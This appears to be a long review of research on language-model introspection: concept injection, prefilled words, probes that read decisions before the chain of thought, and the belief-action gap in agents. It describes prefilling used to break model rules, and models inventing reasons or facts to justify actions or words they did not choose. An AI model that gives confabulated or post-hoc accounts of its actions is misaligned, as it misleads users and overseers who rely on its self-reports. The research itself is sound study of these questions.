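The engineers can still learn about the agent from the adapter. If they attach the same adapter to two versions of the agent and ask the same question, any consistent difference between the reports must come from a difference between the versions. Reports that are right more often than chance therefore depend on the agent's own weights. The adapter is like a probe whose output is sentences. It provides evidence about the agent but doesn't show that the agent can access that evidence without the adapter.

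An adapter could also alter the agent it describes. Goel and colleagues warn that theirs might interfere with the changes it is meant to interpret. Engineers could check for this by leaving the adapter on while the agent works. If the agent stops deleting backups on Fridays, the combined system is describing a habit it no longer has, although the description is still true of the original agent.

Guo and colleagues' experiments avoid this difficulty because the same weights produced the behaviour and the explanation, and the researchers judged the explanations against what the model did after training. But with this method, the company would have to accept an agent that behaves somewhat differently from the one it started with. The method suits engineers who plan to use the trained agent, while an adapter suits those who want to investigate an agent already in use.

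All of these methods teach models to report lasting tendencies, or what they would do in a given case. But a plan that the file agent makes halfway through a run doesn't change its weights. The plan exists only in the text and activations of that run, so an adapter trained to tell one set of weights from another has not been trained to report it.

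## Changing a model's internal activity and asking about it

A model's report about a plan that exists only in its activations is hard to check, because nobody knows in advance what the activations contain. Researchers can instead choose a concept, steer the model with the pattern of activity that represents it, and ask the model what it notices. Because they know what they added, they can tell whether the answer depends on it. Lindsey calls this concept injection and tried it on nine of Anthropic's Claude models. In one experiment, he inserted a word into the model's response and asked whether it had meant to say it.

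### Planting a thought

To get the pattern for "bread", Lindsey gave the model the request "Tell me about bread" and recorded the activations at one layer, just before the reply began. He did the same with 100 other words and subtracted their average:

$$v_{\text{bread}} = h_{\text{bread}} - \bar{h}$$

The subtraction removes what all the requests have in common and leaves roughly what is particular to bread. In a new conversation, he added this vector back at the same layer:

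$$h' = h + \alpha\, v_{\text{bread}}$$

where $h$ is the model's normal activity at a token and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the injection.

In the prompt, the experimenters told the model that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into its mind and would do so on half the trials. They then asked whether the model detected an injected thought and, if so, what the thought was about. The injection started just before this question and continued while the model answered.

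A response counted as a success only if the model first said that it noticed a thought and then named the right concept. A model that said "bread" first could infer from its own words that something was pushing it towards bread, and that inference would fail Lindsey's internality criterion.

Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20 percent of trials at the best injection strength and the best layer, which was about two thirds of the way through the network. When Lindsey injected nothing, the model made no false claims in 100 trials.

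The 20 percent figure is a best case. At low strengths the model usually detected nothing, and at high strengths the concept dominated its reply. Sometimes the model denied detecting a concept that was plainly affecting its reply, as in "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." When Lindsey didn't explain the set-up and asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, just 2 of 50 responses suggested that it was aware of the concept.

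Lindsey tested whether the model claimed to detect a thought only because the vector made it more likely to talk about bread. The prompt invited the model to discuss any concept it liked if it detected nothing, so it could talk about bread without claiming a detection. It still detected the injected thought on 18 percent of 50 trials.

### A word the model did not choose

Some software lets users write the start of a model's reply, and the model then continues as if the words were its own. People use this technique, called prefilling, to get models to break their rules. Developers train models to resist it, so models have become fairly good at detecting words they would not have produced.

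Lindsey gave the model a sentence, such as "The painting hung crookedly on the wall", and asked what word came to mind. He then wrote the model's answer for it, using an unrelated word such as "bread", and asked, "Did you mean to say that, or was it an accident?" The model usually said, correctly, that it was an accident.

He then repeated the conversation, but injected the vector for "bread" while the model processed the sentence, before the word appeared. The text was the same, but the model now often said that it had meant to say "bread", and it made up a reason why the word had come to mind. In one of Lindsey's two published examples, the reason was plausible and the model gave it confidently. In the other, the model began to explain why it had thought of bread, recognised that the explanation was bizarre, and backed away from it.

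Neither reason could have been the real one, because Lindsey had typed the word. The invented reasons resemble those of the people who explained why they had chosen a photograph they had rejected. But the model usually disowned the word unless Lindsey had added the concept to its internal activity, whereas the people accepted the switch without any comparable intervention.

Lindsey measured how often the model disowned the word across 50 sentence-word pairs, and used three controls to rule out simpler explanations.

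Any disturbance might have confused the model enough to make it agree, so he also injected a random concept that didn't match the word, such as "volcanoes" before "bread". The matching concept reduced denials more than a random one did.

The concept had to be active before the word "bread" appeared. When Lindsey injected the vector after the word, into the question, the model's denials did not fall in the same way. This suggests that the model did not accept "bread" merely because the concept was active when it answered.

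The injection might also have made the model misread the sentence as one about bread, which would make "bread" a sensible answer. Lindsey checked whether the model could still copy the sentence word for word during an injection. In a related experiment, he found that at moderate injection strengths Opus 4.1 could both copy a sentence exactly and name the concept injected over it.

Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 showed the largest effect, and many of the other models showed a smaller one.

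### What the judgement depends on

The model's judgement about whether it meant to say "bread" depends on internal activity from before the word appeared. The text was the same with and without the injection, so a model that used only the text to work out what it would have said would have given the same answer both times.

That dependence also let Lindsey fool the model by planting the evidence it used to decide whether the word was its own. The model's "yes" may not have been entirely wrong, though. If the injection would have led it to say "bread" anyway, the model could be right that it intended to say the word, but wrong if it meant that this intention produced the word.

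The experiment does not settle whether the model reads a stored choice or recomputes it. When the model answers the later question, it can use the activations from the sentence, which still contain the injected vector. It could use them to recompute which word the sentence suggests, and arrive at "bread" again. Lindsey acknowledges a range of possibilities between recomputing from the raw text and consulting an earlier prediction of the next word.

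When Lindsey let Opus 4.1 choose its own word, the injection was best at changing that choice about two thirds of the way through the network. An injection at that layer did not make the model accept a prefilled word as its own. The best layer for that was slightly past halfway. If the model judged its intention by fully recomputing its answer, an injection that changed the answer should have changed the judgement too. The difference between the layers suggests that the model has a separate check, although a late injection might also leave the network too few layers to finish recomputing the answer and compare it with the prefilled word.

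Lindsey suggests that such a check could use attention, the part of a network that carries information from earlier tokens to later ones. The check would compare the word in the text with the word that the model's earlier activity had predicted. Tracking which words are likely helps a model predict text, and it would also help the model spot prefilled words.

It is less clear whether Lindsey planted an intention. He recorded the vector when the model was about to talk about bread, so it may represent a readiness to say the word. But a concept can be active when the model has no plan to mention it. In another experiment, Lindsey told Opus 4.1 to think about aquariums while copying out an unrelated sentence. The pattern for aquariums grew stronger in the middle of the network and faded to its normal level by the last layer, so it had essentially no effect on what the model wrote. A researcher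 who only compared the model's words with its earlier activity might therefore mistake a concept the model had no plan to mention for an intention.

A readiness to say one word is also much less than an intention in Bratman's sense, which lasts and shapes later reasoning. To run a comparable test on the file agent, researchers could inject a pattern recorded in runs where the agent was about to delete something, insert a delete command into its log, and ask whether it had meant to run the command. The result might differ, because Lindsey's vectors represented single words, and he leaves open whether the method would work for whole statements, preferences or tendencies to act.

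### Noticing without knowing what

Lindsey counted a detection only if the model also named the concept. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, measured detection and naming separately. They repeated the detection experiment with 821 concepts on two large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. The models made no false claims in a total of 80 control trials. At the best layer, Qwen claimed to detect a thought in 53.9 percent of its coherent responses and Llama in 31.7 percent. But Qwen named the right concept at most 13.9 percent of the time at any layer, and Llama at most 12.9 percent.

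When Qwen guessed the injected concept wrong, its guess was "apple" 75 percent of the time. "Apple" was also Llama's most common wrong guess, at 21 percent. A model with partial access to the concept should make related mistakes, such as "sea" for "ocean", but these models gave common, concrete and pleasant words instead. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models can detect that something unusual has happened but can't reliably identify it.

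The models may name the right concept only because the injection keeps pushing them towards it while they write. When Lederman and Mahowald stopped the injection at the end of the question, Qwen claimed to detect a thought about as often as before, but it mentioned the injected word much less often when the injection had been at a middle or late layer. Correct guesses also came later in its answers than wrong ones (about 43 words in, compared with 12, in one setting), possibly because the injection took time to override the guess "apple".

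Lederman and Mahowald cite contrary evidence from Pearson-Vogel and colleagues, who found that a model's stored activations still held enough information to pick an injected concept out of a list after the injection had stopped. Lederman and Mahowald reply that an injection's effects can persist without the model recognising them as facts about its own state.

If the file agent worked like this, it might correctly say that something odd had affected its processing but misidentify the cause. The warning would be useful, but the user should not trust the explanation.

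### How a "no" becomes a "yes"

In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), including Lindsey, looked inside Google's Gemma 3 27B to find out how it detects an injection. They found features in its later layers that push it to answer "no". These features, which they call gates, are most active when there is no injection and become less active as an injection gets stronger.

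Other features, called evidence carriers, sit in earlier layers and suppress the gates. There are hundreds of thousands of them, and each responds to a disturbance in a particular direction. Some are tied to a subject, such as geology when the concept is granite, while others respond to surprise or a change of topic. Each has little effect individually, but together they can suppress the gates, which allows the model to answer "yes".

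Macar and colleagues tested this account by changing the gates. When they injected a concept but set the gates to their normal levels, detection fell from 39.5 to 10.1 percent. When they injected nothing but set the gates to the levels they have during an injection, the model claimed to detect a thought up to 25.1 percent of the time. So interfering with the gates can make its report false, much as Lindsey's interference with earlier activity made its judgement about "bread" wrong.

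The ability to tell injected trials from ordinary ones appeared only in later training. A version of Gemma trained only to continue text output claims of detecting a thought in about 40 percent of trials, both with and without an injection. Macar and colleagues then compared copies of OLMo 3.1 32B that its developers had released from each stage of training. The ability was absent after fine-tuning on example answers and appeared after direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of answers to make the better one more likely relative to the worse one.

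Macar and colleagues then trained the model themselves, and measured success as the detection rate minus the false alarm rate. Training on pairs of answers gave a score of +14.4 percentage points. Training on only the better answer from each pair gave −13.5 points, and randomly shuffling which answer counted as better gave +0.6. The subject of the answers mattered little, so the model was not simply learning to talk about injected thoughts. They don't know why comparing answers has this effect.

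Later training may also teach models to hide what they detect, because it teaches them to deny having thoughts or inner states. When Macar and colleagues removed the direction in Gemma's activations that drives refusals, its detection rate rose from 10.8 to 63.8 percent, while its false alarm rate rose only from 0 to 7.3 percent. In a separate test, they trained a single vector that was always active. It raised detection by 75 percentage points for concepts it had not been trained on, without adding false alarms.

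A low detection rate is therefore weak evidence that a model registered nothing. Lederman and Mahowald also found that in trials where their models answered "no" when asked if they detected a thought, the middle layers had often leaned towards "yes" 10 to 1,000 times as much as in control trials, before later layers suppressed this signal.

Singh and colleagues argue that behaviour alone cannot establish introspection, and they cite this study of circuits as a first step towards the evidence they want. The study shows in some detail how the report depends on the disturbance. But a network could reduce the activity of its gates after any disturbance without representing that disturbance as a fact about itself.

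### A push towards "yes"

An injection might make a model more likely to say "yes" to any question. Lindsey checked this by injecting the same vectors while asking questions whose answer was "no", such as whether people can breathe underwater. The model did not say "yes" more often.

*Introspection or entropy?*, an online critique based on tests of 14 open models, objects that this check could miss a real push. Let $d$ be how far a network's raw score for "yes" exceeds its score for "no". If those are the only possible answers, the probability of "yes" is

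$$P(\text{yes}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-d}}$$

Suppose $d$, the log-odds that the model answers yes, is −5 when it is asked whether it detects an injected thought and −15 when it is asked whether the Earth is flat. If an injection adds 6 to both, the chance of a yes rises from under 1 percent to 73 percent on the first question, but only to about 0.01 percent on the second. The same shift therefore changes the model's likely answer only to the question about injected thoughts.

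The critique therefore compared changes in the scores. Averaged over the 14 models, injections moved answers to the question about thoughts no further towards "yes" than answers to factual questions, although individual models differed widely in both directions. In several models, injections also moved answers to obvious "yes" questions, such as whether the Earth is round, towards "no". This suggests that injections often make a model less sure of whichever answer it favours.

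*Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (Hahami, Sinha and Jain, 2026) reports an especially clear case in Llama 3.1 8B. Across 40 combinations of layer and strength, the push on the question about thoughts had a correlation of 0.999 with the push on factual questions, leaving nothing that could count as detection.

A simple push towards "yes" doesn't seem to explain the results from larger models so well. When Lederman and Mahowald compared the probabilities of "yes" and "no" inside Qwen3-235B and Llama 405B, they found that injections mostly moved factual questions towards "no". Results from Gemma also count against a simple push. Macar and colleagues took pairs of concepts that Gemma detected easily and injected the difference between them, then its reverse. For 23 percent of the pairs, Gemma detected both injections. If detection came from a single "yes" direction, reversing the vector should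 have pushed Gemma towards "no".

The critique also asked models about one concept while injecting another, such as "oceans" and "masquerades". No model said "yes" significantly more often when the concepts matched. This is good evidence that the models could not tell which concept was present. But Lederman and Mahowald's account predicts the same result, so it doesn't show that the models failed to notice a disturbance.

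Still, the way a question is framed can sway even a large model. Lederman and Mahowald told Qwen that on half of the trials they would give it the feeling of having hands. In one setting, injections made it claim this feeling 29 percent of the time and, when asked about a different scenario, say that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow's mind 16.3 percent of the time. Both rates were lower than its rate of detecting injected thoughts in that setting, so the framing can't explain all of its detections.

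When a thought was injected into Qwen, at many layers it was also about as likely to say that another model had received a thought as to say that it had received one itself. Lederman and Mahowald at first took the layers where it was more likely to report a thought of its own as evidence that it had direct access to its own states. They became less confident when they found that a longer prompt about Qwen itself lowered its detection rate just as much. A gap often remained with a short prompt about another model, but they no longer draw a firm conclusion from it.

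### Asking where instead of whether

A general bias towards answering "yes" can't help a model identify which of several sentences contains an injection. Hahami and colleagues therefore showed models a numbered list of sentences, injected a concept into one of them, and asked for that sentence's number. They moved the injection through every position, so a preference for a particular number could not improve overall accuracy. In another test, they injected the same concept into two sentences at different strengths and asked which injection was stronger.

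With five sentences, guessing would be right 20 percent of the time. At the best layer and strength, Llama 3B found the right sentence about 65 percent of the time and Llama 8B about 88 percent, while Llama 1B did no better than chance. With abstract concepts, the 2B, 4B and 26B models in Google's Gemma 4 family, released in 2026, identified the stronger injection about 85, 90 and 95 percent of the time, where chance is 50 percent.

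These results depend heavily on the injection setting. With ten sentences, where chance is 10 percent, Llama 8B was right every time at its best setting but only 16.8 percent of the time on average across settings, because it could hardly use most of the injections.

Hahami and colleagues also trained models on examples of the sentence task, which raised Llama 1B's average accuracy from 9.6 to 60.6 percent. On the strength comparison, which was not part of the training, its average rose from 30.2 to at most 52.2 percent. That is barely above chance, so it is weak evidence for their claim that the skill transfers to a new task. The model's accuracy at its best setting is better evidence, since it rose from 49.9 to 100 percent after training.

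Rivera and Africa trained a model to detect injections. According to Macar and colleagues, it detected 95.5 percent of them with no false alarms and named 71.2 percent of the injected concepts, none of which were in its training data.

High accuracy doesn't show that a model is examining its own state. Hahami and colleagues use the term "causal bypassing", from Morris and Plunkett, for an intervention that causes a correct report without acting through the state being reported. A strong vector in the fourth sentence might draw the network's attention there and make "4" a more likely answer to almost any question about the list. Researchers could check this by asking the model which sentence an imaginary editor preferred. If it still answered "4", it could pass the original test without detecting the injected vector.

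### Altered text and altered activations

Singh and colleagues worry instead that a model could succeed in Lindsey's detection experiment by noticing that something was odd, without being able to tell that somebody had changed its activations. This could work because nothing unusual happened in the trials without an injection.

They added a "gaslight" condition in which they changed only the text. Before the usual question, they told the model that it was obsessed with a concept and had to mention it in every reply. When the only choices were an injected thought or nothing, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B often chose an injected thought in these trials. Gemma 3 27B did so in 48.5 percent of them, but in only 10.9 percent of the trials with a real injection.

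Arguably, neither choice was correct, because someone had tried to introduce a thought into the models. Singh and colleagues therefore ran a version that offered altered text as a third choice. The table shows the answers of Llama 3.1 70B with one wording of the prompt, in percent.

| What the researchers changed | Said nothing | Said its activations | Said the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 66.1 | 11.7 | 22.3 |
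| Its activations | 21.5 | 40.2 | 37.6 |
| The text | 55.0 | 17.3 | 27.7 |

When the researchers had changed its activations, the model usually reported something unusual, but it attributed this to the text almost as often as to its activations. When they had changed the text instead, it reported more than half the time that nothing had happened, even though the strange instructions were visible. With another wording, it tended to attribute the change to its activations whatever the researchers had done. Singh and colleagues conclude that the models' reports may reflect a general sensitivity to irregularity, though this table suggests that the sensitivity is also patchy.

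Lindsey's models did better on a related task. All nine were well above chance at copying a sentence exactly in one conversation and naming the concept injected over it in another, so they could evidently distinguish the injected concept from the text. But each question specified which of the two to report, so the task didn't require them to identify where an oddity came from. Researchers outside Anthropic can't run the three-way test on Lindsey's models, because they don't have access to the models' activations.

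The three-way test would not settle whether a model introspects, whatever the result. Singh and colleagues accept that a system could represent its own states without knowing what caused them, and that a model could learn to recognise the signature of an injection without monitoring itself. They claim only that Lindsey's detection experiment can't establish introspection, not that the models lack it.

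Singh and colleagues also examined experiments that don't alter a model's activity. Ji-An and colleagues sorted sentences into two groups according to the activations they produced in Llama 3.1 8B, and found that the model could learn from examples to predict a sentence's group. Singh and colleagues showed that a simple classifier could do as well using only the initial representations of the words, before the network's layers had processed them. When they used groups unrelated to the sentences' meaning, the model's accuracy fell almost to that of always guessing the larger group. An injection avoids this particular problem because the text gives no clue to what the researchers have added.

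### Fit or intention

Most of these criticisms are about detecting a thought, and they apply less directly to the prefilled-word experiment. There, a matching concept made the model accept "bread" more often than a random one did, so the content of the earlier activity made a difference. A general push towards "yes" can't explain that result. A mere sense that something is odd can't explain it either, since that would if anything give the model a reason to disown the word.

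Singh and colleagues' worry does apply here in another form. The model may have been judging whether "bread" fitted what was in its activations, without representing anything as its own plan. Researchers could test this by changing the text instead of the activations, such as by mentioning a bakery before the sentence about the painting. They could also ask whether another speaker had meant to say "bread". If the model accepted the word just as readily in both cases, it would be making the kind of judgement anyone can make about someone else's words. A file agent that said "Yes, I meant to run that command" might then be telling the user only that the command fitted the rest of the session.

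## Reading a decision before it is put into words

Researchers can also try to read a decision from a model's internal activity without changing it. Suppose the file agent writes forty lines about disk space and retention rules, then deletes the backups. If a probe could predict the deletion before the agent wrote the first line, the agent may have written those lines to support a choice it had already made. This matters for self-reports because a user who asks why the backups are gone will probably get a summary of those lines.

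### Predicting a tool call

*Therefore I am. I Think* (Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues, 2026) looks for early decisions in two open reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B. Each model received a request and a list of tools, reasoned in writing, and then either called a tool or didn't. The researchers trained a probe to predict this choice from the model's activations just before the first word of reasoning.

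The probe's score is its AUC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen case with a tool call above a randomly chosen case without one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Before the model began reasoning, the AUC was above 0.95 in three of the four combinations of model and benchmark, and above 0.90 in the fourth. It dipped about 5 percent of the way through the reasoning and rose to nearly 1 by the end. The probe's early predictions matched its final ones more than 80 percent of the time.

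Much of this success could come from the request itself. Some prompts offer no suitable tool, and a probe that detected only this would predict many choices correctly. The researchers therefore also steered the models, using the difference between the average activations before the two choices:

$$v = \mu_{\text{tool}} - \mu_{\text{no tool}}$$

Adding the vector $v$ makes a model more likely to call a tool, and subtracting it makes a call less likely. Steering with $v$ reversed between 7 and 79 percent of choices, depending on the model and benchmark. Steering with a vector from an unrelated true-or-false task reversed none.

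In one case, a user asked Qwen to "play baby Shark" when its only tool set the volume. Qwen normally replied that it couldn't play music. When steered, it again noted that the tool only changed the volume, but concluded that it should set the volume to 100, and did so. When steered in the other direction during a search for a hair salon in Pleasanton, it questioned whether the tool needed the state as well as the city, then asked the user for more information.

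Two other models classified how the reasoning had changed. On one benchmark, their classifications matched in 58 cases where steering made Qwen call a tool. In 53 of these, Qwen invented facts, default settings or user preferences to support the call. In the other five, it mentioned an obstacle but dismissed it for weak reasons.

The experiment is weaker evidence that the choice came before the reasoning. Although the researchers calculated $v$ from activations before the reasoning, they added it while the model read the prompt and throughout its reply, so it could have changed the choice at any stage. Qwen was also easier to steer when it reasoned. On the same benchmark, the strongest steering towards a tool call worked in 62 percent of cases with reasoning and 29 percent without. If the reasoning only justified a choice already fixed, it should not have made that choice easier to change.

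### Answers available in advance

*Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) applied a similar method to yes-or-no questions, using five small models trained to follow instructions but not to reason at length. The probe read the activations at the colon in "Let's think step by step:". Its AUC was at least 0.988 in every model on questions about anachronisms and at least 0.993 on questions about whether social behaviour was acceptable. On logic puzzles it was only 0.69 to 0.88.

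Reasoning generally helped the models most on the logic puzzles. It raised Gemma 2 9B's accuracy from 65.4 to 89.6 percent on the puzzles, but only from 87.4 to 87.8 percent on anachronisms. The models seem to have had the easy answers before they began writing and worked out many of the harder ones as they wrote.

A model can have an answer before it writes out its reasoning, but contrary reasoning can still override that answer. When Cox and colleagues replaced the reasoning with an ellipsis, the answer changed in no more than 20 percent of cases for 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task. When they replaced it with subtly wrong reasoning, every model changed more than half of its answers about anachronisms.

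The researchers then steered the models towards wrong answers and had another model check the reasoning for two faults.

| | The conclusion follows | The conclusion does not follow |
|---|---|---|
| Every premise is true | Sound reasoning | Non-entailment |
| At least one premise is false | Confabulation | Hallucination |

In a case of confabulation, a steered model supported its answer by stating that Lionel Messi is a basketball player. In a case of non-entailment, a model correctly repeated that limes were the cheapest fruit on a stand, then concluded that this was implausible. Both labels describe faults in an argument, and an explanation could avoid both faults while still leaving out the real cause of a choice.

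In a sample of 200 of these reasoning texts, the judging model classified 108 as hallucination, 47 as confabulation and 40 as non-entailment. It mistakenly classified the other five as sound. Steering thus often damaged the reasoning in general, and hallucination became more common with stronger steering. The cases of non-entailment are more informative, because the answer changed but the reasoning did not change to support it. However, the researchers kept steering while the models wrote their final answers, so they may simply have pushed the models towards a particular final word.

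Cox and colleagues also tested a reasoning model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B. The probe did much worse than in the other models, except on anachronisms, and steering changed barely more answers than a random push did. They suggest that reasoning models work out their answers largely in the text they write. Esakkiraja and colleagues did steer reasoning models, but they used different models and studied tool calls, so the two results don't directly conflict.

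A small experiment suggests how reasoning might override an early inclination. In *Committed Before Reasoning*, Jo (2026) told Qwen3-8B that a car wash was 100 metres away and asked whether to walk or drive there to wash a car. The model recommended walking in 194 of 210 runs, although the car has to be there. Jo used an activation oracle, a model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. From activations just before the recommendation, the oracle answered "walk" in 10 of 16 runs that recommended walking and in 5 of 6 that recommended driving, compared with 17 percent of the time on unrelated prompts.

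Jo suggests that the model starts out inclined to walk and that long reasoning occasionally overrides this. But if the oracle answers "walk" immediately before the model writes "drive", it may not be reading the decision. The oracle's accuracy also depended heavily on how the question was worded. On activations taken after the model had begun writing a recommendation to walk, the oracle was right in 11 of 16 runs when asked "walk or drive", but in only 2 of 16 when asked what answer the model would give.

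### Stopping the model partway

Researchers can also interrupt the model and make it choose. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, using a text-based nine-by-nine grid with walls. The agent had to collect a key, pass through a locked door and reach a goal.

The agent was gpt-oss-20b. At each step it saw the whole grid and whether it had the key, but not its earlier moves. It reasoned in writing and then chose left, right, up or down. The world is simple enough for the researchers to know the best moves in every position.

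To find out which move the model preferred partway through, they cut off its reasoning, added a fixed phrase that forced an immediate answer, and recorded the probability of each move. They did this at up to 80 points in each of 1,276 decisions, usually about 20 tokens apart. If $\hat a_k$ is the most probable move at point $k$, the commitment point is

$$k^{*} = \min\{\,k : \hat a_{k'} = \hat a_k \ \text{ for all } k' \ge k\,\}$$

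The model commits to a move at the first point after which its preferred move never changes. If its preferred moves at five points are up, left, up, right and right, it commits at the fourth.

The preferred move settled at a median of 49 percent of the way through the text, after changing six times on average. The average probability of the move the model finally made rose from 0.35 in the first tenth of the text to 0.92 in the last quarter.

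Okcu and colleagues also found a stated commitment in 753 decisions, meaning a sentence in which the agent settled on its final move, with no later sentence mentioning a different one. In all but one of these decisions, the preferred move settled before the stated commitment. The median lead was 523 tokens, and the median length of the reasoning across all 1,276 decisions was 1,480 tokens.

The 99.87 percent is less surprising than it looks, because the definition makes a stated commitment come late, and once the text has announced a move, a forced answer will usually agree with it. The lead of 523 tokens is more informative, but the model was often still changing its preference while it compared moves in writing. The text typically first mentioned a possible move 30 percent of the way through, and the preferred move settled before that mention in only 37 percent of decisions.

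A forced answer also shows only what the model would do if it had to stop. That preference might last only because nothing later in the text changes it, whereas an intention in Bratman's sense resists reconsideration. The researchers can identify the commitment point only by looking back over the whole text. Even when the model gave its eventual move a probability above 0.9, its preference still had a 9 percent chance of changing again before the end.

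### The belief-action gap

An agent can make a bad move because it is wrong about where it is, because it values the wrong things, or because its move doesn't fit its own beliefs and values. The belief-action gap measures how poorly the move fits those beliefs and values.

To calculate it, Okcu and colleagues needed estimates of the model's beliefs and values. They trained probes to estimate from its activations how likely it took each state to be, where a state $s$ is a position together with whether the agent has the key and whether the door is open. They estimated the value $g(s)$ of each state by inverse reinforcement learning, which works backwards from an agent's choices to what it seems to prefer. If $q$ is the estimated belief and $T(s,a)$ is the state that move $a$ leads to from $s$, the gap is

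$$R = \max_{a'} \mathbb{E}_{s\sim q}\big[g(T(s,a'))\big] - \mathbb{E}_{s\sim q}\big[g(T(s,a))\big]$$

The first term is the expected value of the best move given the agent's beliefs, and the second is the expected value of the move it made. The gap is zero if the agent made the move that was best given its beliefs.

Okcu and colleagues constructed an example in which the agent's belief is spread over nine squares. Averaged over those squares, moving up is worth 3.95 and moving right is worth 2.47. The agent moves right, so the gap is

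$$3.95 - 2.47 = 1.48$$

An agent given its exact square could choose the best move for that square, worth 5.34 on average. The further 1.39 is therefore lost because the agent lacks this information, and doesn't count towards the gap.

In the experiment, the model's moves fitted its apparent beliefs better after it had reasoned. The average gap was 0.268, compared with 0.467 when it had to move without reasoning. The better fit did not come from more precise beliefs, since the probes named the model's exact square 34.8 percent of the time before reasoning and 13.1 percent after.

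These figures depend on estimated values that, in positions not used to fit them, predicted just 29.2 percent of the moves made without reasoning and 45.2 percent of those made after it. Some of the gap may come from errors in these values rather than from the model acting against its preferences. Three cases provide more direct evidence. In each, the model tried to walk into a wall, but when asked separately about the same grid, it correctly said that the way was blocked. An agent like this could describe its situation accurately and still make a move that the description would not lead anyone to expect.

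### Borrowed reasoning

If the preferred move settles halfway through the text, the second half might play no part in the choice. To test whether the text affects the choice, Okcu and colleagues gave the model the grid from one decision and the start of its reasoning from a second, in which it had made a different move. Across 396 such pairs, the move from the second decision had an average probability of 0.60 to 0.67, depending on how much of the reasoning they included. The move the model had originally made on the grid averaged only 0.13 to 0.17. The first tenth of the reasoning was enough to produce this effect.

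Adding a single sentence could also change the model's preferred move. A sentence saying that the model's second choice was the correct move always changed the preference when the model had given its eventual move a probability below 0.7, and changed it 62.5 percent of the time when that probability was at least 0.95. A neutral sentence changed it in 9.6 percent of cases.

By contrast, editing the activations had little effect. The researchers edited them at the last dozen tokens before the forced answer, where a small network could predict fairly well how decisive the model was. When they added a direction associated with a particular move, the model switched to that move 3.6 percent of the time, no more often than with a random direction. Replacing all the activations at those tokens with ones from another decision produced the intended move at most 20.8 percent of the time.

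These results suggest that the text influences what the agent does, and they are consistent with an agent that commits to a move by writing. However, in the borrowed reasoning, about two thirds of the sentences before the commitment point describe the grid, so the model may have picked a move that suited the position described there rather than adopting a choice from the text.

Another objection is that the added sentence tells gpt-oss-20b which move is correct, so the result may show only that the model follows explicit answers, and not that its own reasoning normally determines its choice. *The Last Word Often Wins* (Garcia, 2026) reports that small models given worked solutions to maths problems mostly followed an explicit statement of the answer. Qwen 2.5-3B answered correctly 95 percent of the time when wrong reasoning ended with the right answer, but only 40 percent of the time when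 correct reasoning ended with a wrong one. A much larger model, Qwen 2.5-32B, followed the wrong last line only 1 percent of the time.

The failed edits don't show that activations are unimportant. Text affects a model's later choices only through the activations it produces, so borrowed reasoning must also work by changing them. Okcu and colleagues tested a limited set of edits at one place in the text, and they had no edit already known to control this model's moves with which to check their method.

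### The next word or the decision

*When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (Han, Kim and Jeon, November 2026) raised a different objection to reading decisions from activations. A model comparing several candidates writes their names as it goes. Just before it writes a name, its activations must contain whatever is needed to produce that name. A probe could therefore detect the upcoming name, and a researcher could mistake that name for the model's decision.

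Han and colleagues tested this with puzzles that had several possible answers. They examined Qwen3.5-4B's activations just before it first mentioned a wrong candidate and before it had named the right one. They trained one probe to predict the next candidate the model would mention and another of the same design to predict its final answer. The first was right 96.6 percent of the time, compared with 23.4 percent by chance. The second was right 22.1 percent of the time, close to the 18.6 percent expected by chance. Llama-3.1-8B gave similar results.

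They also tested the probe at several points before the final answer first appeared in the conclusion. It did no better than chance sixteen tokens before the answer, but its accuracy was 39.3 percent four tokens before and 85.7 percent one token before. A researcher who looked only at the last figure might think the probe had detected a decision, when it had detected only that the model was about to write the word.

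To check that the probe could detect a final answer, Han and colleagues added an artificial signal for the answer to the activations. At a tenth of its full strength, the signal raised the probe's accuracy to 31.7 percent. The probe could therefore detect an answer in this form, although it might have missed one that the model represented differently.

The pattern reversed when Qwen3-8B reasoned about exam questions. A different probe beat its baseline by 62.8 percentage points for the final answer, but by only 23.0 points for the next option mentioned. The probe identified the final answer well above the baseline even before the text had referred to any option. When the model answered wrongly, the probe gave the model's answer 79.8 percent of the time and the correct one 11.5 percent, so it predicted the model's answer rather than the correct one. The model, task, probe and positions all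 differed from those in the puzzle experiment, so nobody knows which of them reversed the result.

Han and colleagues' objection applies less to the probes that Esakkiraja and Cox used before any reasoning, because the next word there began the reasoning and didn't name the answer. It applies more directly to probes within the reasoning, especially near its end. A probe that predicts a tool call almost perfectly at the last token of reasoning may do so only because the call comes next.

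### Decisions that form late

On some tasks a model can't choose correctly until it has worked through the problem. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested probes on 12 tasks, including one that asks whether a digit appears an even or odd number of times in a list. While a model was still counting, a probe could predict its answer only about half the time, which is no better than guessing. The probe's accuracy passed 90 percent only when the model had counted the last digit. On easier tasks the probe could find a rough signal of the answer early, which Xu and colleagues attribute to pattern matching rather than a precise plan.

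In Garcia's experiments, too, probes found that models writing their reasoning had settled on an answer early in less than 5 percent of cases. If the file agent's choice of which folder to delete depended on adding up the sizes of many folders, it probably couldn't have chosen before doing the sum.

Training can also affect when a decision forms. In *Why2Speak*, Mendi and Bent (2026) had Qwen3-8B follow a group conversation and decide at each point whether to speak. They compared the ordinary model, which reasoned first, with a version fine-tuned to decide immediately. The table gives the AUC for predicting the decision with probes and with classifiers that saw only the conversation text.

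| Version and moment | Probe on activations | Text of the conversation alone |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons first, before reasoning | 0.664 | 0.631 |
| Reasons first, after reasoning | 0.976 | |
| Decides immediately, at the prompt | 0.997 | 0.621 |

Before the ordinary model reasoned, its activations added little information about its decision beyond what was in the conversation. The fine-tuned version's decision was readable in its activations from the start. The probe's score of 0.976 after reasoning is harder to interpret, since the probe may have picked up the conclusion the model had just written.

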